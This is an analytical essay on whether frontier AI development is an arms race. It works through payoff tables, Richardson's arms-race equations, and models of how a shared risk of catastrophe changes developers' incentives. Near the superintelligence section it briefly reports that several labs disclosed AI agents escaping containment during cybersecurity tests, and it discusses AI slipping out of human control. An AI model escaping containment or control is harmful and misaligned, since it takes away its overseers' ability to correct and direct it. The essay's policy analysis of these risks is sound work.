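# Whether AI development is an arms race, and when going fast pays a developer

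## The claim that no AI developer can afford to slow down

AI developers, also called labs in the industry, are the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the top four. Many people at these companies think that capabilities are growing faster than the methods for keeping AI systems under control. The usual reason given for not slowing down is that the first company to do so would lose its place to a rival, and the technology would arrive anyway.

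The claim that no AI developer can afford to slow down combines two ideas. The first is that developers are going fast while watching one another, and the second is that going fast is the best choice for each of them. The second does not follow from the first, because companies can be wrong about their own interests. If the second is true, only an outside force or a binding agreement is likely to slow the industry down. If it is false, a developer may have selfish reasons to slow down, at least under some conditions.

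### Who makes the claim

On 28 July 2026 employees of several rival developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about AI systems that take over AI research. Such systems could speed up the development of their own successors, and the signatories fear that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They write that society may need to buy time, but that each company and each country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means limiting capability growth to a speed that safety work can match, without stopping it. The statement does not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

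The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The number of names passed 1,200 within a day or so and had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted it on his blog on 2 August. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early tally of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its AI division DeepMind. That is roughly 4% of the three workforces combined, with Anthropic at nearly 10% and Google's division at 2%. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, while xAI was notably absent.

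The signatories see the pressure from the inside, so the statement is good evidence that developers feel it. It is weaker evidence that giving in to the pressure benefits them, and the signatories' comments differ on this point. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally," which describes what developers are willing to do. A colleague, Shantanu Jain, made the stronger claim that continuing is by default "in the interest of individual corporations and countries."

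Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* soon called the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because a joint slowdown might make AI safer, but a company or country that slowed down alone could lose out to the rest. The claim that developers "cannot slow down" is therefore about the consequences of doing so. The leading AI startups could in theory slow their progress at any time, as an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, *The problem with slowing down AI*, points out.

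### What the developers compete for

Customers are the most obvious thing a developer could lose by slowing down. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* describes a scenario in which OpenAI spends another six months on safety testing while Anthropic and Google continue at full speed, and OpenAI loses its technological lead.

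Capital matters as much, because the biggest models need very expensive data centres. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to dominate the market before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers also compete for the few people who know how to train a leading model, and these people move between rivals. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation and public warning set off much of the debate in September 2026, had worked on training at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

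The last prize is being first to build AI that does AI research. If a developer's models speed up the work on its next models, a small lead might grow into a large one, and a company that fell behind at the wrong moment might never catch up. That speedup is no longer a distant prospect. Axios reports that by June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

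### Payoffs, best replies and equilibria

Game theory offers a way to check whether these prizes make speed the best choice. The players in this game are two developers, A and B. Each can either race, which means giving up safety or other value to reach a capability sooner, or hold back. Each combination of choices gives each player a payoff, a number for how good that player considers the result. The payoffs in this table are invented. The first number in each cell is A's and the second is B's.

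| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

A's best reply is the choice that gives A the most, given B's choice. If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's best reply whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 3 each, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. This result is an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. A developer that switched to holding back by itself would drop from 3 to 1.

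This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two arrested robbers. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of four payoffs. From highest to lowest, they go to a player who defects alone (8 in the table), each player when both cooperate (6), each player when both defect (3), and a player who cooperates alone (1). The entry also points out that the players need to know very little. A can decide to race without forming any opinion about B, because racing is A's best choice whatever B does.

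The result changes if a developer that races alone gets 5 instead of 8, perhaps because a rushed system's failures hurt it more than the extra customers help. If B races, A still does better by racing, which gets it 3 instead of 1. But if B holds back, A now gets 6 by holding back and only 5 by racing. Neither choice is dominant any more, and there are two equilibria: either both hold back or both race. Both developers prefer the first.

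Game theorists usually call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a rabbit each. "Trust game" is a plainer name, since each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. A philosophy teacher who writes as ikaxas argues in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, that competition over advanced AI can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending mainly on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be.

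The description in Axios is incomplete because its two comparisons fit both sets of numbers. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, slowing together is better than racing together, and slowing alone is worse than keeping up. The games differ in whether a developer would still want to race if it were sure that its rivals were holding back. People who say that nobody wants to be the only one to slow down have not answered that question.

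Some writers do answer it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes, argued in 2024 that an arms-control deal between the United States and China would be unstable, because each side would be tempted to break it and rush to superintelligence, and a side that fell months behind might never catch up. In the table's terms, he thinks the lone racer's payoff is closer to 8 than to 5, or far above both. If he is right, and if the same holds between companies, the prisoner's dilemma is the correct model and assurances from rivals will not help much.

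In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more conditional conclusion than their title suggests. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), a technology that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of arriving first exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration. When the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable, roughly as in a trust game.

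The two developers may also have different payoffs. Suppose A has the trust-game payoffs and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, its best reply is to race too, and both get 3. A rival with a strong enough reason to race can therefore make racing the best choice for a developer that would otherwise have been willing to hold back. This is probably the most defensible form of the claim that nobody can slow down alone, but anyone making it would have to establish facts about the rival's payoffs.

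### What "individually advantageous" means

A choice is individually advantageous for a developer if it raises that developer's own expected payoff, given what its rivals are likely to do. The expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by probability. Let *p* be the chance that B holds back. With the trust-game numbers, A's expected payoff is 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 5*p* if it holds back and 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 2*p* if it races. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above two thirds. For example, racing is better when *p* is 0.5 (4 against 3.5), and holding back is better when *p* is 0.9 (5.5 against 4.8). With the original numbers, the expected payoff from racing is exactly 2 higher whatever the value of *p*.

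None of this depends on what developers are actually doing. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to chess champions who play chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the event is not a chess tournament, and if they came to win prizes they are making a mistake. Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing heavy burdens on others and giving up on coordination. Both justifications work only if the incentives are those of a race.

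Some people think developers are making this mistake. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that the case for racing out of self-interest underestimates the risks, overestimates the private benefits and neglects the alternatives. Mowshowitz believes that moving resources into safety work would be "selfishly good" for individual labs even without any agreement, because more trustworthy models would sell better, but he gives no figures to support this.

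A developer's own payoff includes profit, the standing of its researchers, and the lives of the people who run it, who would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone else. There is also a moral argument that a careful company should stay in front because a careless one would otherwise take its place. That argument may be right, but it is about what is good for the world rather than the developer's own payoff, and it needs evidence that the company is the more careful one.

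A developer's interests can also differ from those of developers as a group. In the first table, each developer does better by racing, yet the two get a total of 6 when both race and 12 when both hold back. The table leaves out effects on the public. Bengio and colleagues describe a familiar market failure in which a developer's costs do not include all the harm its product does to society. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim bears much of the harm. Cooperation between developers does not automatically benefit the public either. Rivals that agree to produce less can raise their profits at their customers' expense, which is why discussion of a joint slowdown raises competition law concerns. A slowdown that made everyone safer would also delay any good the models might do.

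### What the answer depends on

Whether a developer benefits from going fast thus depends on several quantities, which Grace listed in an earlier article for TIME, *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023). The first is how much safety a developer gains by going slower. A developer that holds back for six more months of testing loses customers for no benefit if the testing would catch nothing important, but every payoff for holding back goes up if it would remove most of the danger.

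Grace also asks how much one party's safety work reduces the risk for everyone. A developer whose safety methods spread to its rivals protects itself against their accidents as well as its own, which gives it a reason to invest in safety. But a rival that expects to get those methods for free has less reason to develop its own.

The claim also depends on whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. In the table, a developer that holds back alone gets 1. If it got 4 instead, because the runner-up still did decent business, holding back would be the best reply to a racing rival in both versions of the game.

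Whether racing makes sense also depends on how much danger each additional racer adds. Grace pictures a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Someone decides to sprint because Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully. A second sprinter adds little danger if Bob alone would break the ice. But if the ice would hold one runner and not two, joining in is a terrible idea even for someone who cares only about himself.

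Finally, much depends on how others respond. In the table, both developers choose at once, so A's decision cannot affect B's, but real developers watch each other. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers, A does better by holding back if doing so raises the chance that B holds back by more than 40 percentage points, but does worse if B takes A's restraint as an opportunity.

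## What makes a competition an arms race

Many people are building AI very fast, but that doesn't show that speed is each builder's best selfish move. Grace suspects this distinction is too subtle to survive in public debate. To keep the two questions apart, she adds a second image to that of the chess champions, the Trojan horse. In the Greek legend, the people of Troy dragged a huge wooden horse into their city as a trophy, and enemy soldiers climbed out of it at night and opened the gates. Grace imagines several cities, each hauling in a horse before its enemies can. Because the horses may hold treasure or soldiers, the fact that every city wants one doesn't show that any city would benefit from bringing one in.

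The horse comparison is unfair in one respect, because developers do test their models before release, just as a city could look inside its horse first. But testing takes time, and a developer in a hurry is reluctant to spend it.

Grace uses this image to challenge the race as an excuse for burdening other people or for giving up on coordination. Both excuses depend on the race being real. If the prize is doubtful, the other competitors may be easier to persuade than they seem. A developer that wants to put other people's families at risk to win the prize should first show that it exists.

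### How an arms race works

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, calls the result one of the two main tools for understanding arms races, the other being game theory. Let *x* and *y* be the armaments of two countries. Richardson assumed that they change over time as follows:

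d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which one country's arsenal grows. *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, while *α* and *β* measure how much the expense and weariness of maintaining its own weapons hold it back. *g* and *h* represent standing grievances, and are negative for a country that is content.

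If the second country adds one unit of arms, the level at which the first country stops building rises by *k*/*α* units. This raises the second country's stopping level by *l*/*β* times that amount, so a full round of reactions multiplies the original increase by *kl*/*αβ*. The reactions die away and both arsenals settle at a steady level if *αβ* is greater than *kl*, but each round is bigger than the last if *αβ* is smaller. For example, with *α* = *β* = 2 and *g* = *h* = 10, both countries settle at 10 units if *k* = *l* = 1 but never stop building if *k* = *l* = 3.

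Countries with no grievance can still escalate. When *g* and *h* are changed to −10 in the second example, two equal arsenals shrink if they start below 10 units but grow without limit if they start above 10. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quote Richardson's conclusion that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness. The notes also cover a variant in which each country reacts only to the gap between the two arsenals. That system always stabilizes, so two rivals who only want to keep level do not produce a runaway race.

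Richardson said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think." They model how people behave, whereas the prisoner's dilemma models their incentives, so two developers could behave exactly as the equations predict even if doing so is a mistake for both.

The evidence for the equations is also weaker than it first looked. Richardson tested them on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The total grew faster as it got larger, and the relationship was almost exactly linear, but it rested on only four data points. Smith explains that the same growth could come from pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, or from both sides reacting to a third country. Later studies found limited support for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan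 seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Similarly, two developers whose spending rises together may be reacting to each other or to the same customers.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race in *Arms Races* (1958) as a competitive peacetime build-up by two states or coalitions that grows out of conflicting aims or mutual fear. Each side has to be reacting to the other, so he excluded the expansion of the US Navy in the 1880s and 1890s, which apparently had nothing to do with what any other power was doing. If every state wanted a fixed quantity of weapons, whatever the others had, arms races would be impossible. Huntington also rejected the idea of a "general" arms race among many powers, which he thought was usually several two-sided rivalries added together. This makes the term awkward to apply to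 the AI industry, which has four leading developers.

States that want nothing from each other can also end up in an arms race. Jervis (1978) explained why in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, which is the dilemma in the title. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but a navy big enough for that also threatened any country with colonies or a coast. British leaders could promise not to misuse it, but they could not bind their successors, and there was no authority above states to enforce the promise.

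The security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending. If defence is cheaper, a state can answer its rival's new weapons with a smaller addition of its own, the rival answers with a smaller one still, and the build-up stops, as in Richardson's stable case. Arms races are likely when attack has the advantage and states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, a combination Jervis calls "doubly dangerous."

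Jervis also gives an example of how people reason themselves into such a race. In 1903 a British officer compared three possibilities for a railway near the Persian border with Afghanistan: only Britain builds one, only Russia does, or both do. He concluded that Britain should build, but he never considered that neither might. People often make the same omission when they argue that a developer must go fast because its rivals will.

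An arms race doesn't have to be a prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist George Downs writes in his encyclopedia entry *Arms Race* that different "games", or patterns of incentives, drove different historical races, and that no single strategy works in all of them. Rivals in a trust game can also get stuck building up, each because the other is, even though both would be better off if neither did. So even if AI development is an arms race, a developer might still prefer to hold back if it could trust its rivals to do the same.

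### Patent races and arms races

In a patent race, several companies spend money to be the first to make an invention, and the race ends when one of them wins the exclusive legal right to it for a number of years. The other companies lose the money they spent but are no less safe than before, and a company that thinks it will lose can drop out. Economists' models of these races depend largely on how much more the winner gets than the runner-up.

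An arms race has no fixed end point. Huntington thought it could end in war, in an agreement to stop, or in one side giving up. He listed thirteen races since 1840, and the editors who reprinted his essay in 1987 counted five that ended in one of the world wars and three that ended in arms control. A state that drops out while its rival keeps building may find itself at the rival's mercy, so it needs either an agreement or a good defence before it can safely stop.

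An arms race in the full sense therefore has several features that a patent race may lack. One side's gain is the other's loss. Each side cares about its strength relative to the other's, because the weapons have little other value. The contest has no natural end. Each side also controls its own weapons, which people who studied battleship races had little reason to mention. AI for sale to customers, AI for armies and AI that surpasses humans differ a good deal on these points.

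### AI as a commercial product

Two AI developers can both have a good year if the market grows, even though one loses when a customer switches to the other, whereas two hostile navies cannot both gain on each other. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, argues that profit drives innovation in AI, that the leading companies are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the best measures of their success. Revenue is worth having even for the company in second place, but the second-best navy may be of little use against the best.

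Some of the spending may have nothing to do with rivals. A company that builds a data centre because customers are waiting for it is more like the US Navy of the 1880s than like Britain and Germany before 1914. But commercial AI does resemble an arms race in having no end point, since each new model soon has a successor. If AI that does AI research turned a small lead into a permanent one, the competition would have an end and would look more like a patent race with an enormous prize.

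Jervis explains why rivals in the same contest may feel very different pressures. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he would rather have a share of the stag and trusts the other hunters. States that can survive being cheated can wait to see what others do. The same reasoning applies well to companies. A startup that must keep raising money to pay for its next model is in a similar position to the starving hunter. Google has other profitable businesses, so it can be more patient, at least financially.

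The theory's assumption that no authority stands above the players is the one that applies least well to AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI are under the same government, whose courts and regulators could hold both companies to the same limit. The argument that slowing down is impossible because nobody can enforce an agreement may hold between the United States and China, or between an American company and a Chinese one, but it holds between two companies in San Francisco only if their government is unwilling to act.

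### AI for armies

Military AI comes closer to a classic arms race. A better system for finding targets makes one army stronger and its enemy less safe. The system's value depends heavily on what the enemy has, and there is always a better one to build. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to integrate AI into a variety of systems and argued that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins."

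Jervis's two conditions for a bad security dilemma may both hold for AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that AI can strengthen computer defences but is also a powerful tool for breaking them, so a rival cannot easily tell how a new system will be used. Some of the analysts they cite also expect AI to favour attackers, for example by helping them invent biological weapons.

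Military AI also fits less well with Huntington's view that rivals can race only if they have some information about each other's arms, even if it is poor. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues add that current measurements of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A state that cannot see its rival's strength cannot match it exactly, but it can still assume the worst and build against that. If two states both overestimate their own strength, both may expect to win a war.

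It is also unclear whether AI weapons will do what people want, a risk that navies did not have to weigh against speed when they built battleships. In the same statement about speed, Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it.

These arguments concern states and do not make two companies in the same country military rivals. If Anthropic and OpenAI both supply the US armed forces, they are competing for a contract, and a better model from one makes the country safer for the other's staff too.

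### AI that surpasses humans

The case for calling AI an arms race is strongest for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Some writers think the first state to build it could dominate all the others. If they are right, a state whose rival built it first would lose everything. But the contest would also end once one state succeeded, which makes it less like an ordinary arms race.

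Huntington described states with a similar goal. They wanted an "absolute" weapon, one so good that they would need no further military effort whatever other countries did. He was suspicious of such goals. After its Army Law of 1893, Germany's rulers believed that no other power could surpass their army, so they stopped building it up and turned to building a navy. In 1911 they suddenly discovered that they were behind on land and had to rush to catch up.

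Whether superintelligence would be different is an open question. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others think that spies would soon wipe out any lead. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains conflicting views on whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all. If it did not, the first state to build AGI would have an advantage, but its rivals would still have their missiles.

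The bigger difference is that a superintelligent system might not obey whoever built it. In a classic arms race, one side can at least in theory get ahead and win, but Grace wrote in TIME that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing can be the losing move. Rendall and colleagues count three dangers in a race to superintelligence. Being overtaken and setting off a war are familiar from earlier arms races, but losing control of the technology altogether is new. Present systems, though far from superintelligent, give some reason to take this last danger seriously. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, according to Ben Hayum's *Sovereign Agents*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

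States may race even when they risk losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." Officials who think that way about a foreign rival might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI because they consider defeat worse. This reasoning does not transfer easily to companies. An executive who comes second to another American company loses a great deal of business but is still alive and probably rich. Accepting a large chance of everyone's death to avoid that outcome would be very hard to justify on selfish grounds.

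### The dispute over the label

Critics objected to the phrase "AI arms race" before today's models existed. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety, from the dangers of talking as if there were one. They also granted that the talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and states such as China had announced plans to lead the world in AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) argued that both competing and cooperating with China would serve American interests better than an arms race approach.

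Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at CNAS, is the bluntest of these critics. He recounts that in 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defence, said there might be an AI arms race but "we're not yet in it." Three years later, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argued that there was still no such race. He still saw risks in military competition. People could lose control of their weapons, wars could speed up, and countries that merely believed they were in a race could skimp on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

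In the trust game, holding back was the better choice only if the rival was more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. Two players who both meant to hold back will therefore race if each becomes convinced that the other is racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk of a race would make no difference, because both would race anyway. The critics' worry about language is therefore strongest if the payoffs are those of a trust game.

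The reply to the critics is that AI has changed since they wrote. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons as something that all future strategy between states must take into account. He pictures an AI system as a country of 100 million geniuses, of whom 10 million could work on military strategy, 10 million on drones and 10 million on weapons research. A nation three years behind, he writes, could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. President Trump said in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A month earlier, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." *The Great AI Game*, by the Austrian institute oiip, similarly treats AI as a first-past-the-post contest for the two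 leading powers, the United States and China, but not for other countries.

This is a good reply to anyone who still thinks of AI as an ordinary consumer product, because it shows that a large lead could matter enormously to a state. But a comparison based on a three-year gap is much less informative about a gap of a few months, and speed is not always the best way to handle a strategic asset. Amodei himself does not conclude that the United States should simply go as fast as it can. He wants democracies to deny advanced chips to their adversaries and the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

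An arms race also needs a second side. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, judging by its public statements and actions. They do not yet see secrecy or technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which would be odd for a country in a race. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies spread that story through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind it, so the two accounts are not independent. China's public behaviour is also limited evidence, because a government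 would have reason to hide such a programme.

AI companies have an interest in the claim that the United States is in an arms race with China, since politicians use it to argue for light regulation. Lawfare reports that in May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing by saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden AI developers. The claim may still be true, but it would not follow that each American developer must go as fast as it can. If Anthropic slowed down and OpenAI did not, the United States would still have OpenAI's models. The race between states affects a single company's choice mainly through its government, which may refuse to slow all the companies at once for fear of China. Each company's best choice would then depend on the payoffs between it and its domestic rivals.

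## How a shared risk of disaster changes the best choice

Two companies competing for customers can each reasonably hope to win, but that hope is worth less if the product might destroy them both. A shared disaster is a catastrophe that wipes out every developer's payoff, whoever caused it. The extreme case would be an AI system that escaped human control and killed everyone. Arithmetic can partly determine how likely the disaster must be before racing stops being worthwhile, and Grace worked through a simple version of the calculation in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022).

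### Grace's three games

Two players each have 10 units and choose whether to build something, which uses up 1 unit, or pass. In the first game, which Grace calls the arms race, a player that builds while the other passes takes everything the other has. The builder ends up 9 better off, after subtracting the unit it used on weapons, and the other player loses 10. If both build, neither can take anything from the other, and each loses the 1 unit it used. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which building is better whatever the other player does. If the other player passes, a player gains 9 by building instead of 0 by passing, and if the other player builds, it loses 1 instead of 10.

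In the second game, the suicide race, building by either player destroys everything. A builder loses 11 units, its original 10 plus the 1-unit cost of building. A player that passes loses 10 if the other builds, and nothing otherwise. Passing is now better whatever the other player does. Even a player certain that its rival will build would only lose 1 more unit by building too.

The third game combines the first two. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed, and otherwise the rules of the arms race apply. A lone builder loses 1 for building and then has equal chances of losing or gaining 10, for an average of −1. If both build, each loses 1 and has a 50% chance of losing another 10, for an average of −6. A player that passes while its rival builds loses 10 for certain, either to the disaster or to the rival.

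| A's average payoff | Arms race | 50% risk | Suicide race | Risk *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A builds alone | 9 | −1 | −11 | 9 − 20*p* |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 | −1 − 10*p* |
| A passes, B builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

With a 50% risk of disaster, A should do whatever B does. If B passes, A gets 0 by passing and −1 by building. If B builds, A gets −6 by building and −10 by passing. So a large enough risk turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, and an even larger risk removes any reason to build.

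### How much risk is enough

Grace gives payoffs only for these three cases, but the last column of the table extends her example to any probability of disaster *p*. If the rival passes, building is better than passing when 9 − 20*p* is above zero, that is, when *p* is below 0.45. If the rival builds, building is better when −1 − 10*p* is above −10, that is, when *p* is below 0.9. Building is therefore dominant when the risk is below 45%, and passing is dominant when it is above 90%. Between those limits, the best choice is to match the rival.

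When the risk of disaster is above 90%, nobody needs a treaty. Grace compares this situation to people not eating sand. Almost nobody wants to eat sand, so people don't have to promise one another to avoid it. They only need accurate information about it. The comparison works only if everyone who could build the technology believes the risk is that high, and few AI developers do.

In the middle range, A can still do better by building if it thinks B is likely enough to build. Suppose A thinks B will build with probability *q*. A's average payoff is (1 − *q*)(9 − 20*p*) + *q*(−1 − 10*p*) if it builds and −10*q* if it passes, so building is better when *q* is above (20*p* − 9)/(10*p*).

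At *p* = 0.5, that limit is only 20%. If A thinks there is a 25% chance that B will build, A should build too, even though B will probably pass and building has a 50% chance of destroying them both. This is because building against a player that passes leaves A 1 unit worse off than passing would, whereas passing against a builder leaves it 4 units worse off than building would. A peaceful equilibrium can therefore be very fragile, but it becomes more stable as the danger grows. The limit rises to 50% when the risk of disaster is 60%, and to about 71% when the risk is 70%.

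The players also act on their own estimates of the risk, which may differ. If A puts it at 60% and B puts it at 30%, A is in a trust game and B is in a prisoner's dilemma. If A knows this, A will expect B to build and will build too, even though A thinks a disaster is more likely than not. In a case like this, better evidence about the risk would help more than promises.

### When a disaster is much worse than defeat

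Grace made these numbers up, and she points out that human extinction would be more than ten times as bad as the cost of building AI. The example is more useful with variables in place of most of the numbers. Let *G* be what a lone builder gains if there is no disaster, *L* what the player that passed loses to the builder, and *D* what each player loses in a disaster. Building still costs 1.

A developer who builds alone gains on average if (1 − *p*)*G* − *pD* − 1 is positive, which means *p* is below (*G* − 1)/(*G* + *D*). This limit falls quickly as the disaster gets worse. With *G* = 10, it is 45% when *D* is 10, about 8% when *D* is 100, and just under 1% when *D* is 1,000. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reaches similar figures with a slightly different model, in which the race becomes a trust game at a risk of 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1%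 if doom is 99 times as bad. According to the same post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

A commenter on the post questioned whether this applies to real people, since for an individual, building superintelligence soon could be the difference between dying of old age and living for a very long time. Someone who thinks so may value winning almost as much as they fear doom, and if *G* and *D* are equal and both large, the limit goes back up to nearly 50%. This is a fair point about some executives, but a rival that succeeded might share its life-extending medicine, in which case winning the race would add little to an executive's lifespan.

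The other limit, which applies when B builds, does not depend on *D*. A then gets −1 − *pD* on average by building and −(1 − *p*)*L* − *pD* by passing. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels, and building is the better choice when *p* is below 1 − 1/*L*. Below that limit, a developer in this model that regards extinction as a million times worse than defeat should still race if it is sure that its rival will.

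That conclusion assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If A's entry instead raises the probability of disaster from *p* to *p* + *e*, A gains by building against B only if *e* is below ((1 − *p*)*L* − 1)/*D*. With *D* = 100, *L* = 10 and *p* = 0.5, the limit is 4 percentage points, so if joining would raise the risk from 50% to 55%, A should stay out even though B is racing. The limit is higher when the disaster is less severe, reaching 40 points with Grace's original *D* of 10.

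The harm from losing, *L*, does not appear in the first limit. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* concludes that fear of losing can never turn a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma, because a player cannot lose to a rival that is holding back. This is a good answer to people who argue that the race is inescapable because second place would be terrible. But the larger *L* is, the less sure a player needs to be that its rival will build before it should build too. With *G* = 10, *D* = 100 and *p* = 0.5, if *L* is 10, A should build only if it thinks B is more than 92% likely to build. If *L* is 100, that threshold falls to 48%.

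### The dispute over which game it is

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues can produce either game. In Grace's games, nobody gets the technology if both players pass, but in the RAND model one country reaches AGI even if both keep to the baseline pace, so the risk that matters is the extra danger caused by haste. The RAND model's setup is closer to the choice AI companies face, since a company that slowed down would keep building models.

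If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country imposes a loss *c* on both, representing dangers such as losing control of the system or a war between great powers. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of arriving first by 0.5 − *x*, which is worth 0.5 − *x* times the gap between the prizes for first and second place. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than *c* and a trust game if it is smaller.

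For example, suppose that first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20 and *x* is 0.2. If both countries hold back, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 60. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning to 80%, which adds 0.3 × 80 = 24 to its payoff before subtracting the shared loss from the risk of disaster. If that loss is 10, the country gets 74 by accelerating alone, so it will be tempted to accelerate. If the loss is 40, it gets only 44, so it does better by holding back. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate any of these quantities for the real world, so we cannot tell from their model which game the United States and China are playing.

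In this model, accelerating is the best reply to a country that accelerates, however large *c* is, because the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country made a catastrophe more likely. In the example, a country should keep to the baseline pace against an accelerating rival if accelerating too would add more than 24 to the cost. The researchers also mention that other assumptions could fail. For instance, small accidents might cause a public backlash that slowed an accelerating country down, or the two countries might disagree about how large the risks are.

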